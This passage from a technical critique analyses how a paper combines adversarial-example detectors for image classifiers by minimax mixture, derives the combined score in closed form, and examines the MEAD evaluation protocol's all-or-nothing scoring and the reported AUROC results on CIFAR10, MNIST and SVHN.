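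In the 2023 version of the work, Granese and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser from the SciPy library instead. The main results are the same in both versions, as one would expect from two solvers of the same problem.

### The score in closed form

Neither solver is actually necessary. Each detector outputs a single probability, and a short calculation from the objective gives the score directly. (The formula below is not one of the paper's results.)

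For a fixed $q$, the divergence $D(q_k\|q)$ is a convex function of $q_k$, with its minimum of zero at $q_k=q$. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the detector furthest from $q$ is always the one with the lowest output, $a$, or the one with the highest, $b$. As $q$ rises from $a$ to $b$, its divergence from $a$ grows and its divergence from $b$ shrinks. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

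$$D(a\|q)=D(b\|q)$$

Writing out both sides and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{H(a)-H(b)}{b-a}$$

The combined score is therefore the logistic function of $(H(a)-H(b))/(b-a)$, with the entropies in nats. If all the detectors agree, $a=b$ and the score is their common output.

Two results in *Sequential Transmission Over Binary Asymmetric Channels With Feedback* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) confirm the formula. The first is the standard fact that, at capacity, every input with a positive weight has the same divergence from the optimal mixture. Detectors with outputs strictly between $a$ and $b$ have a smaller divergence, so their weight must be zero. The second is an explicit formula for the optimal weights of a channel with two inputs and two outputs. Substituting $a$ and $b$ into it gives the same score.

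Kumar and Manolakos (2012) prove in *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* that each optimal weight in a two-input channel lies strictly between $1/e$ and $1-1/e$, or about 37% and 63%. This limits how far one detector can shift the score, which always falls between 37% and 63% of the way from the lowest output to the highest. They also describe capacity as the radius of the smallest "information ball" that contains all the distributions, with the optimal mixture at its centre. For a pool of detectors, this ball is the interval from $a$ to $b$, and its centre is somewhat off the midpoint because KL divergence is not an ordinary distance.

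### What the rule does

| Detector outputs | Plain average | Minimax mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.30, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.848 | 0.87 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.153 | 0.13 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.03 |

In the first row, $H(0.01)$ and $H(0.99)$ are equal, so the score is the logistic function of 0, which is 0.50. In the fifth row, $H(0.01)=0.056$ and $H(0.30)=0.611$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 0.29 gives $-1.91$, and the logistic function turns this into a score of 0.13. In the last row, the same calculation gives $-3.56$ and a score of 0.03.

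One confident detector is enough to raise the score well above its usual level for natural inputs. The pool is meant to work this way, since perhaps only one detector has learned to recognize a matched attack. This would also explain how the pool reached an AUROC of 98.8% on an attack that the Gini detector missed completely. If the other three detectors gave high outputs and the Gini detector a low one, the scores would be around 0.5, far above those of natural images on which all four detectors give low outputs.

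A false alarm raises the score as much as a correct detection does. The score in the second row is 0.50 whether the input is an adversarial image that only one detector detects or a natural image that one detector wrongly flags. If the threshold is 0.4 and the lowest output is 0.01, the mixture flags the input whenever any detector's output exceeds about 0.86. If each of four detectors exceeds that value on 1% of natural images, and no two do so on the same image, the pool flags 4% of natural images.

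The number of detectors that agree does not affect the score. One detector at 0.99 and three at 0.01 give the same score as three at 0.99 and one at 0.01. Adding a detector to the pool changes the score only if its output is a new highest or lowest value. This is useful when the pool contains near-copies, such as the ACE, KL and FR detectors, which could otherwise outvote the Gini detector. But it also ignores the extra evidence that agreement between independent detectors provides.

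At the natural default threshold of 0.5, the mixture flags an input exactly when $a+b>1$. It flags an input when the detectors' outputs are 0.60 and 0.41, but not when they are 0.99 and 0.005. So a single detector, however confident, can't raise the score much above 0.5 when another is confident of the opposite.

As the last row shows, the score stays low when no detector reacts.

### What the upper bound changes

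The original objective can also be solved by hand. For a fixed $q$, the cross-entropy is linear in $q_k$, so again only $a$ and $b$ matter. The best score is the point between $a$ and $b$ closest to 0.5. For outputs of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01, that score is 0.30, more than twice the mixture's 0.13.

Replacing the objective with its upper bound therefore produces a different rule, which is probably better for ranking inputs. Under the original objective, every input with $a$ below 0.5 and $b$ above it scores exactly 0.5. For example, outputs of 0.99 and 0.49 tie with outputs of 0.51 and 0.01, while the mixture scores the two pairs 0.78 and 0.22. The upper bound is thus better justified by its practical benefit than by its tractability. However, the mixture isn't optimal for the cross-entropy objective that the derivation started from.

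### Agreement with the pool is not detection

Granese and colleagues describe the cross-entropy as "the measure of the agreement" between the combined detector and a detector in the pool. The objective does not take into account whether the input is adversarial. If all four detectors give an adversarial image a score of 0.01, a combined score of 0.01 matches them exactly. The worst-case divergence is then zero, the best possible value, but the combined detector misses the attack.

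An objective for detection error would instead minimise the highest error rate over the attacks, but computing that rate requires examples of each attack, which this defender doesn't have. The paper's claim that the mixture minimises the strongest attacker's success therefore holds only if each detector's output is taken as correct for its own attack.

Even under that reading, the mixture isn't the obvious choice. Suppose each detector has learned its own attack perfectly from equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs. Then $q_k/(1-q_k)$ is the likelihood ratio $r_k$ from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best test against an attacker who picks one of the four attacks at random uses the average of the four ratios. For outputs of 0.99, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01, the ratios are 99, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.01. Their average is 24.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96, whereas the mixture gives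 0.50.

The difference comes from how the two rules use a low output. If a perfect ACE detector outputs 0.01, the input is much more likely to be natural than to come from the ACE attack, but this is not evidence about the Gini attack. When the ratios are averaged, a ratio of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the total and takes nothing away. In the mixture, a low output counts as evidence that the input is natural, so it can cancel a high output from the detector that matches the attack.

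The two rules can also rank inputs in opposite orders. If two detectors output 0.99 and 0.01 for one input, and 0.60 and 0.50 for another, averaging the ratios gives the inputs scores of 0.98 and 0.56. The mixture gives them 0.50 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

The argument for the mixture is that real detectors are imperfect. Changing an output from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies its ratio by about 100, so one overconfident detector would dominate the average. The mixture limits that detector's influence, which is a sensible precaution when the defender can't check how reliable any of the detectors are.

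### What else has to be true

The guarantee assumes that the pool contains an effective detector for every attack. The derivation doesn't use this assumption, since it works for any set of numbers between 0 and 1, but the result offers protection only if the assumption holds. If the highest output is $b$, the score is at least the logistic function of $-H(b)/b$, whatever the other detectors give. This minimum is 0.49 for $b=0.99$, 0.41 for $b=0.9$, and 0.20 for $b=0.5$. With a plain average, the minimum falls as the pool grows. For example, one detector at 0.99 and three at zero average 0.25.

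This minimum is useful only if natural images score below it. By symmetry, if one detector outputs 0.01 for a natural image, the image is guaranteed to score no more than 0.51, which isn't low enough to separate it from an attacked image at 0.49. Natural images score clearly lower only if every detector in the pool gives them low outputs. A detector that recognises its own attack but often raises false alarms therefore makes the pool worse, even though it meets part of the definition of "effective".

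The method accepts any detector, supervised or not, whose output can pass for a probability, but it assumes those probabilities are accurate. The formula uses the actual values of the outputs, not just their order. Suppose detector A gives two images 0.90 and 0.55, while detector B gives them 0.20 and 0.47. The mixture scores the images 0.56 and 0.51. Halving A's log-odds, a common correction for overconfidence, changes its outputs to 0.75 and 0.525. A's AUROC stays the same because its ranking of images hasn't changed, but the combined scores become 0.47 and 0.50, so the second image now ranks above the first.

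A related problem is that the outputs of a detector trained on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images assume that half of all inputs are adversarial. If the true share is 1%, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only 50%. Correcting all the outputs for the true share before combining them can also change how the mixture ranks images.

The guarantee assumes an attacker who ignores the detectors. The objective takes a maximum over the detectors in the pool, and their outputs are fixed before the calculation begins, so the opponent in the game can only choose which detector to compare the score with. A real attacker who knows about the detectors can change the image until their outputs are low, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. It also doesn't cover tampering with the pool, which Granese and colleagues name as a limitation in the 2023 version.

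### A bound for a new attack

For an attack outside the known set, Granese and colleagues adapt a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, which concerns classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then meet another. The result is

$$e_{\text{new}}\ \le\ e_{\text{old}}+d+c$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ is the detector's error rate on natural inputs mixed with known attacks, and $e_{\text{new}}$ is its error rate when the new attack replaces them. The distance between the old and new attacks is

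$$d=2\sup_B\big|P_{\text{old}}(B)-P_{\text{new}}(B)\big|$$

or twice the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of images $B$. The last term, $c$, is the average disagreement between the correct labels in the two settings. It is usually small, but need not be zero. A slightly rotated street number could be an ordinary photograph in one setting and the product of a spatial transformation attack in the other.

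The proof first replaces the old labels with the new ones while keeping the old inputs, which changes the detector's error rate by at most the disagreement between the labels. It then replaces the old inputs with the new ones. This changes the probability of the set on which the detector is wrong by at most $d/2$, because no set's probability changes by more than that. The bound would therefore still hold with $d/2$ in place of $d$. Tian (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 2*, gives a bound of the same kind using total variation, which equals $d/2$.

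The bound can be tightened further. Ben-David and colleagues compare all inputs in the two settings, while Granese and colleagues compare only the attacked ones. Natural images are the same in both settings, so the false alarm rate can't change, and the miss rate can rise by at most $d/2$. If half of the inputs are adversarial, the overall error rate rises by at most $d/4$.

The distance runs from 0, for identical attacks, to 2, for attacks that never produce the same image. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the original bound is uninformative once $d$ reaches 1. The two-dimensional example from the previous section includes both informative and uninformative bounds. The test built for attack A, which adds 2 to the first coordinate, has a false positive rate of 5% and misses 36% of attacked inputs. With equal numbers of natural and attacked inputs, its error rate is 20.6%. The table compares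 the bounds with the test's actual error rate on two new attacks. The labelling term is zero here because the calculation counts false positives and misses directly.

| New attack | Distance $d$ | Original bound | Bound with $d/4$ | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1.9 to the first coordinate | 0.08 | 28.5% | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Adds 2 to the second coordinate | 1.69 | 189% | 62.7% | 50% |

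For a slightly weaker version of the same attack, the original bound is informative and the tighter one is almost exact. For an attack in a different direction, the original bound is uninformative, and the tighter one guarantees nothing better than the 50% error rate of a detector that never flags an input.

The bound also holds for any detector, including NSS or a single shallow network, so it gives no reason to expect the mixture to do better than other detectors on an unmatched attack. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a large distance between attacks doesn't show that a detector will fail. In the same example, the chi-square test catches 42% of the inputs from each of A and B, although the distance between the two attacks is 1.69.

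The distance also cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. Two samples of adversarial images will almost never have an image in common, so a naive estimate is 2, even when both samples come from the same attack.

They address this by considering only the sets on which two classifiers from a limited class can disagree. This gives a smaller distance that can be estimated from unlabelled samples, but it adds a term for sampling error. For linear detectors that take ten logits as input, with 10,000 images from each setting and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 0.60. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about half a million images from each setting. The shallow networks are much more flexible and would need far more images.

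None of this helps with an attack that nobody has seen, because there are no images to sample. A tester who has images from a new attack usually made them and so knows which are adversarial. Counting the detector's errors directly is then easier and more precise than estimating a bound.

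## Choosing the attacks and the rule for counting a detection

A tester who counts a detector's errors directly must decide which attacks to run and how to count an image when the detector catches some altered versions of it and misses others. MEAD is a fixed procedure for both decisions, and Granese and colleagues use it again in the 2024 paper for the setting where no detector matches the attack.

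### The procedure

1. Attack the classifier on each test image with every attack strategy in the collection.
2. Discard the altered versions that don't fool the classifier.
3. Group the remaining versions by norm and perturbation size.
4. Run the detector on the natural images and on the remaining versions.
5. Within each group, count an image as a true positive if the detector flags all of its remaining versions, and as a false negative if it misses at least one. Count the natural images separately, as true negatives or false positives.

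Step 5 is the all-or-nothing rule, which counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every version that fools the classifier. Suppose PGD attacks an image through the four losses, and only the ACE version fails to fool the classifier. If the detector flags the KL and FR versions but not the Gini version, the image counts as missed.

A detector flags every version of an attacked image exactly when the lowest score among them is above the threshold. The rule therefore in effect gives each attacked image its lowest score, and AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image's lowest score is higher than a random natural image's score.

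For each clean dataset, Granese and colleagues produce 134 adversarial datasets, one for each attack strategy:

| Norm | Attacks | Sizes | Attacks per size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | PGD with four losses | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| $L_2$ | PGD with four losses | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| $L_2$ | CW, HopSkipJump, DeepFool | One setting each | 1 | 3 |
| $L_\infty$ | PGD, FGSM and BIM with four losses each | 6 | 12 | 72 |
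| $L_\infty$ | Square Attack at 0.125, CW at 0.3125 | One each | Added to the 12 | 2 |
| None | Spatial transformation | One setting | 1 | 1 |

These form 24 groups, the largest with 13 simultaneous attacks. Each group contains attacks of one norm and size, so "all attacks" means all attacks of that norm and size. The rule changes nothing for the four groups that contain a single attack. Three of the ten results in each $L_2$ average come from such groups, so the $L_2$ averages understate the effect of the rule.

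### The formula and the text disagree

Granese and colleagues define the set of true positives as

$$\{(x,y) : \forall \ell\ \ f(a_\ell(x)) \ne y \ \text{ and }\ d(a_\ell(x),\gamma)=1\}$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the version of $x$ that the attack with loss $\ell$ produces, $f$ is the classifier's label and $d$ is 1 if the detector flags the input. Read literally, this requires every attack to fool the classifier. The accompanying text counts only the attacks that succeed, and a worked case later in the MEAD paper follows the text. A formula that matches it would require at least one attack to succeed and the detector to flag every version that does.

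The difference matters for anyone who codes from the formulas. If one attack fails on an image and the detector flags the other three versions, the image counts as a true positive under the text's rule. Under the printed formulas it is neither a true positive nor a false negative, because a false negative requires a successful version that the detector missed. Suppose all four attacks succeed on half the images, only two succeed on the other half, and the detector catches each version independently 90% of the time. The text's rule gives a detection rate of 73%, while the formulas give 55%. Images on which at least one attack fails are common. On CIFAR10 with an $L_1$ budget of 40, for example, the FR attack succeeds on only 54% of images.

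Step 2 compares the classifier's label with the true one, but as written it doesn't require the classifier to have labeled the natural image correctly, so an image that the classifier already mislabels can count as a successful attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples only for images that the classifier labels correctly. On MNIST, each of MEAD's four PGD attacks succeeds on about 1% of images at $L_2$ sizes of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.3125. Because this rate doesn't rise with the size, it may be little more than the classifier's ordinary error rate. It also leaves only about 100 of the 10,000 test images to measure the detector on.

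### How misses accumulate

Suppose every attack succeeds on every image, and a detector catches 95% of the adversarial images from each attack. The share of original images for which it catches every adversarial version depends on whether the misses fall on the same originals.

| Number of attacks | Same images missed each time | Independent misses | No image missed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
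| 4 | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 13 | 95% | 51% | 35% |

The middle column is $0.95^K$ for $K$ attacks. A detector with independent misses must catch 98.7% of each attack's images to reach 95% over four attacks, and 99.6% to reach it over 13. The false positive rate is the same for every $K$, because the detector scores each natural image only once.

### What guessing scores

This asymmetry changes the chance level of AUROC. Suppose a detector gives every input an independent random score, and the threshold is such that it flags a share $t$ of all inputs. The false positive rate is then $t$, and the rate at which it flags all $K$ versions of an image is $t^K$. The area under that curve is

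$$\int_0^1 t^K\,dt = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

If a detector guesses, the natural image's score and the $K$ adversarial scores are all equally likely to be the lowest. The detector ranks the pair correctly only if the natural image's score is the lowest, which happens with probability $1/(K+1)$. That is 50% for one attack, 20% for four and about 7% for 13.

If the guesser instead gives all versions of an image the same random score, the lowest score equals the others, and AUROC is 50% for any number of attacks. Real detectors fall between independent and identical scores. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same image, guessing gives an AUROC of about 29% for four attacks and 18% for 13. Failed attacks also raise the chance level, since they leave fewer versions to catch. At an $L_1$ budget of 40 on CIFAR10, an average of 2.8 of the four attacks succeed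 per image, which puts the chance level for independent scores at 25% or slightly more.

So a multi-attack AUROC below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. KD-BU, a supervised detector, combines estimates of how densely natural images surround an input in the classifier's last hidden layer and how uncertain the classifier is. Granese and colleagues call it worse than a random detector in most settings. Its AUROC on CIFAR10 averages 36.8% for the $L_\infty$ groups, but each of these groups contains 12 or 13 attacks. In every single-attack test on both datasets, KD-BU scores at least 52.8%. AUROC figures alone can't show whether its 36.8% beats guessing, because that depends on how strongly its scores for different versions of the same image are correlated.

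The 9.4% for NSS is a different case. It comes from the $L_\infty$ group at 0.125, which contains the Square Attack. NSS gets the same 9.4% whether the test includes the four attacks of a single loss or all 13, so one attack must be responsible. At the neighbouring sizes, which lack the Square Attack, NSS scores 96.0% and 97.3%. The chance level for one attack is 50%, so NSS does appear to rank these images below natural ones.

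But the success counts don't fit that score. With the ACE loss, an average of 3.21 of the four attacks at this size succeed on each image, compared with 2.85 of three at the neighbouring sizes. The Square Attack therefore seems to fool the classifier on only about 36% of images. If NSS handles the other 64% as well as it does at the neighbouring sizes, its AUROC for the group can't be much below 60%. Perhaps the scoring kept Square Attack images that step 2 should have removed. This mismatch is worth checking because the group also produces the largest improvement over NSS that the 2024 paper reports.

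### Results for five detectors

The fifth detector in MEAD, MagNet, is unsupervised and relies partly on how well a network trained on natural images can reconstruct the input. The table gives average AUROC over the seven $L_1$ sizes. At each of these sizes, a single-loss test contains exactly one attack. The KL and FR scores are within one point of the ACE scores.

| Detector | CIFAR10, ACE | CIFAR10, Gini | CIFAR10, all four | MNIST, ACE | MNIST, Gini | MNIST, all four |
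|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4% | 67.8% | 62.9% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| KD-BU | 70.0% | 74.3% | 50.9% | 59.9% | 61.4% | 45.6% |
| LID | 69.6% | 88.9% | 50.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% | 79.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MagNet | 49.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

(MEAD's summary table has 79.8% for feature squeezing on all four MNIST attacks, but the seven individual results average 78.3%.)

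On CIFAR10, combining all four losses lowers KD-BU and LID by 18 or 19 points relative to their worst single loss, while NSS loses about four points and MagNet loses none. LID's largest fall comes at a budget of 40, where it scores at least 83.8% on each loss but 54.9% on all four together, so it must miss largely different images under different losses. MagNet is at chance on every loss in $L_1$ on CIFAR10, but its scores move together, so combining the four attacks leaves it at 50%. Independent scores would have lowered it to around 25%.

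MEAD's overall averages give the spatial transformation attack the same weight as each of the three norms. MagNet has the best overall AUROC on MNIST (93.4%) and would still lead without that attack. On CIFAR10, NSS leads only because the attack is included. Over the three norms alone, NSS would average 66.3% and feature squeezing 67.7%. Even with the attack included, NSS flags an average of 66.1% of natural CIFAR10 images when its threshold catches 95% of the attacked ones (its FPR at 95% TPR). At the largest $L_\infty$ size, this rate is 100%, although its AUROC is 82.5%. The all-or-nothing rule especially worsens FPR at 95% TPR, which depends on the hardest images, because each extra attack is another chance for an image to become one of them.

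Scores in different norms aren't directly comparable. In $L_\infty$, even MEAD's "single-armed" results, which use one loss, combine PGD, FGSM and BIM under the all-or-nothing rule. Granese and colleagues find $L_\infty$ attacks the hardest to detect, which they explain by noting that the more attacks a group contains, the more likely it is that one goes undetected. The finding therefore partly reflects the number of attacks in each group.

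### Why a combined score can be higher than a single one

Feature squeezing scores higher against all four losses together (75.4%) than against Gini attacks alone (73.5%), even though adding attacks cannot raise an image's lowest score. This happens because the two tests use different images. If the Gini attack fails on an image and the ACE attack succeeds, the image is left out of the Gini test but included in the combined one.

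At an $L_1$ budget of 40, the Gini attack succeeds on 70% of images and the ACE attack on 95%, so at least a quarter of all images enter the combined test without a Gini version. Feature squeezing has an AUROC of 71.4% on Gini attacks and 99.0% on attacks that use the other three losses. If those three losses never added a miss, averaging the two scores in these proportions would give about 79%. The reported combined score is 74.6%, partly because the other losses do add misses.

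Single and combined scores are easier to compare when both use the same images, such as only those on which every attack succeeds. That set is smaller and may be easier to fool, so the number of images should appear next to each score.

### Which attacks to include

Under the all-or-nothing rule, an attack adds to the test only if it gets past the detector on an image for which the detector catches every other attack, so a long list of similar attacks may add very little. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses this principle to build collections of attacks for testing classifiers. At each step, its method adds the attack and number of iterations that improve the collection most per extra iteration. On 45 leading defences, the resulting collections matched or beat existing ones in all but one case. A tester of detectors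 could use the same method and count newly missed images as the improvement. MEAD's $L_\infty$ groups aren't built this way, and they include both PGD and BIM, which differ mainly in where they start.

Weak attacks are a separate problem. In a test of a classifier, a poorly tuned attack that fails makes the classifier look robust. MEAD drops failed attempts at step 2, so a weak attack leaves the detector fewer versions to catch and makes it look better. Croce and Hein trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the classifier is very confident. Their alternative, AutoAttack, combines the Square Attack, FAB (a white-box attack that looks for minimal changes) and two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper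 had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than ten points lower. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

Some of MEAD's attacks show signs of the same problem. On CIFAR10, doubling the $L_1$ budget from 20 to 40 raises the success rate of the KL attack only from 61% to 62%, and the FR attack from 52% to 54%. ACE reaches 95%. Granese and colleagues attribute ACE's advantage to the classifier having been trained with cross-entropy. The starting point may be another reason. The KL loss is at its minimum of zero on the unmodified image, so its gradient there is also zero. FGSM and BIM start at that image, and PGD starts close to it.

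### Other scoring rules and the attackers they describe

| Rule | Calculation | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | Average of the detection rates | Picks an attack at random |
| Worst single attack | Lowest of the detection rates | Tests all attacks in advance, then uses the best one on every image |
| Per-attack table | One detection rate per attack | None in particular |
| All-or-nothing | Share of attacked images with every successful version flagged | Tries every attack on each image and uses one that passes |
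| AutoAttack | Share of images on which every attack fails | The same, but facing a classifier with no detector |

These rules can rank different detectors as best. Suppose four attacks each fool the classifier on the same 100 images. Detector X misses the same 20 images under every attack. Detector Y misses 10 images under each attack, and no image is missed under more than one attack. Detector Z misses 30 images under one attack and none under the others.

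| Detector | Mean | Worst single attack | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% | **80%** |
| Y | 90% | **90%** | 60% |
| Z | **92.5%** | 70% | 70% |

Each detector wins under one rule. Among real detectors on CIFAR10, feature squeezing is closest to Z in that it is weak on one loss, and LID is somewhat like Y in that its misses are scattered.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for evaluating a defence against the most effective attack on each image. A real attacker won't choose at random from a list of mostly ineffective attacks, so a long table of good results is no evidence of a strong defence if one attack in it works. The table is still useful for diagnosis, such as finding which kind of attack a defence is weak against. The success rate of the strongest single attack is a better summary, but it can still make a defence look far too strong. Suppose there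 are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and each attack succeeds on exactly one image, different for each attack. The strongest single attack then has a success rate of $1/n$, while an attacker who chooses the best attack for each image succeeds every time.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends per-image reporting, but adds that in practice the worst single attack is often very close to the per-image worst case. MEAD shows that this roughly holds for NSS and MagNet but not for KD-BU and LID, where the AUROC under the worst single loss is at least 18 points higher than the combined AUROC.

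AutoAttack's rule, like the all-or-nothing rule, counts an image as a failure if any attack on it succeeds, but the denominator is different. If attacks fool the classifier on 30 of 100 images, and the detector flags every successful version for 20 of them, MEAD's detection rate for the detector is 67%. AutoAttack's rule counts all 100 images, so the whole system of classifier and detector withstands the attacks on 90%. Both figures are averages over images, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that such an average doesn't describe results on the images that are easiest to attack.

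Choosing image by image also demands more of the attacker. Goodfellow notes that it may be unrealistic when the attacker has little time, when a service bans accounts that seem to be trying out attacks, or when the defence is random and the same input may fail on the second attempt. To pick the version that passes a detector, the attacker also needs to see the detector's decisions, but MEAD assumes an attacker who doesn't know the detector. Such an attacker could submit all the versions and hope that one passes. A defender who receives 13 near-copies of one image and flags 12 of them would have good reason to distrust the remaining one, but the rule still counts the image as missed.

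The theory behind the minimax mixture describes a weaker attacker. In the 2024 paper's threat model, the attacker selects one strategy and then draws an altered input from it. The fitting measure is performance against the worst single attack, or the mean across attacks if one takes literally the simplifying assumption of Granese and colleagues that all strategies are equally likely. Their experiments instead use the all-or-nothing rule, under which every strategy counts for every image. A combination of detectors that was the best against the worst single strategy could therefore come last in those experiments, as detector Y does in the table.

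## Running the test with a matched detector for every attack

In their matched experiments, Granese and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing rule but use only attacks that resemble the pool's training attacks. Every attack is PGD in $L_\infty$, the same algorithm and norm as in training. With the ACE and Gini losses as an example, one test goes like this:

1. Choose a perturbation size from 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.5.
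2. Attack each test image once with the ACE loss and once with the Gini loss, and discard versions that don't fool the classifier.
3. Combine the ACE and Gini detectors, and no others, into a minimax mixture.
4. Score the mixture under the all-or-nothing rule.
5. Score NSS on the same images, first alone and then as an extra member of the pool.

Four losses allow eleven combinations of two or more. The published tables cover ten of them at each size, omitting the combination of ACE, FR and Gini, for a total of 60 tests per dataset. Adding a loss to a test also adds a detector to the pool, so the set of losses and the set of detectors change together.

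### Results on CIFAR10

Each cell below gives AUROC followed by FPR at 95% TPR, both in percent.

| Size | ACE+KL attacks, NSS | ACE+KL attacks, pool | All four losses, NSS | All four losses, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 91.0 / 35.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 87.3 / 46.7 | 95.6 / 18.8 |
| 0.0625 | 98.9 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 8.9 | 97.3 / 8.0 |
| 0.125 | 99.7 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.6 | 96.8 / 7.8 |
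| 0.25 | 99.7 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.6 | 96.5 / 8.1 |
| 0.3125 | 99.7 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.6 | 96.3 / 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 99.7 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.6 | 96.5 / 8.1 |

Against ACE and KL attacks, the pool is almost perfect at every size. With all four losses, it performs much better than NSS at the smallest size, roughly the same at 0.0625, and clearly worse from 0.125 upwards.

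The pool has the higher AUROC in 30 of the 60 tests, and NSS leads in the other 30. The pool leads in the 24 tests without the Gini loss and in the six Gini tests at 0.03125, and NSS leads in the remaining Gini tests. So even when every attack is matched, the minimax guarantee doesn't ensure that the mixture beats a strong single detector, because it limits the mixture's divergence from the detectors in its own pool, which doesn't include NSS.

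The body of the paper shows matched results only at 0.03125, the one size at which the pool leads on every combination. Granese and colleagues conclude from those results that combining specialised detectors works better than using a single general one. The appendix results support this for small perturbations and for attacks that produce confident mistakes, but not for larger Gini attacks. The paper reports no repeated runs, so gaps of half a point, like the AUROC gap at 0.0625, are too small to rank the two methods.

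### Why the score falls when Gini joins

Either the Gini attack or the Gini detector could have caused the fall. Granese and colleagues also tested the full pool of four detectors on one loss at a time, which helps to separate the two possible causes.

| Size | ACE attack only | Gini attack only | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 99.1 / 0.9 | 94.8 / 21.5 | 95.6 / 18.8 |
| 0.0625 | 99.3 / 0.8 | 97.4 / 8.0 | 97.3 / 8.0 |
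| 0.125 | 99.3 / 0.7 | 97.3 / 7.2 | 96.8 / 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.3 / 0.8 | 97.1 / 7.3 | 96.5 / 8.1 |

The Gini attack alone accounts for nearly all of the fall. (At 0.03125, the combined test looks slightly easier than the Gini test, probably because it includes images on which the Gini attack failed.)

Adding the Gini detector makes the results slightly worse. At 0.125, the pool of ACE, KL and FR detectors scores 100.0 / 0.0 when it has to catch all three of its matched attacks. With the Gini detector added, the pool scores 99.3 / 0.7 on the ACE attack alone, which should be an easier test.

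Gini attacks are hard for this pool to detect because some natural images also lie near the decision boundary, and ten logits aren't enough to easily tell them apart from attacked images. A larger perturbation doesn't make detection much easier, since the attack has the same target at any size. As the perturbation size increases from 0.0625 to 0.5, the pool's FPR with all four losses stays between 7.8% and 8.2%. The classifier mislabels 6.7% of natural test images, so many of the false alarms may be ambiguous images, although the tables aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

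NSS uses the pixels instead, and a larger change to the pixels leaves a larger trace regardless of the logits. At perturbation sizes of 0.125 and above, NSS has an AUROC of at least 99.6% with or without the Gini loss.

The result also depends on which other detectors are in the pool. At 0.125, the Gini detector scores 97.1 / 7.3 when combined with ACE but 95.3 / 9.4 when combined with FR. Adding the KL detector and its attack to FR and Gini raises AUROC to 96.6%, and adding ACE as well raises it to 96.8%. Extra attacks normally make the all-or-nothing rule harder to satisfy, so the extra detectors must be improving the mixture. Only the highest and lowest outputs affect the mixture's score, so the added detectors must be giving some attacked images a higher output than the rest of the pool does, or some natural images a lower one.

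### SVHN and an impossible pair of scores

| Size | ACE+KL attacks, NSS | ACE+KL attacks, pool | All four losses, NSS | All four losses, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 90.0 / 0.9 | 97.4 / 13.5 | 88.8 / 2.1 | 91.9 / 25.9 |
| 0.0625 | 91.3 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 91.2 / 0.0 | 94.6 / 6.0 |
| 0.125 and above | 91.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 91.3 / 0.0 | 94.8 / 6.0 |

On SVHN, the pool has a higher AUROC than NSS in all 60 tests, but NSS has the lower FPR in 40 of them. In the other 20, both have an FPR of 0.0%.

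AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR can legitimately disagree, but 91.3 / 0.0 isn't possible for a complete ROC curve. If the detector catches 95% of attacked images with almost no false alarms, it catches at least 95% at every higher false positive rate too, so the area under the curve must be about 95% or more. In general,

$$\text{AUROC} \ge 0.95\,(1-\text{FPR at 95\% TPR})$$

This check is quick to run on any published pair. The pool's 94.8 / 6.0 passes because 94.8% is above the 89.3% minimum for an FPR of 6.0%.

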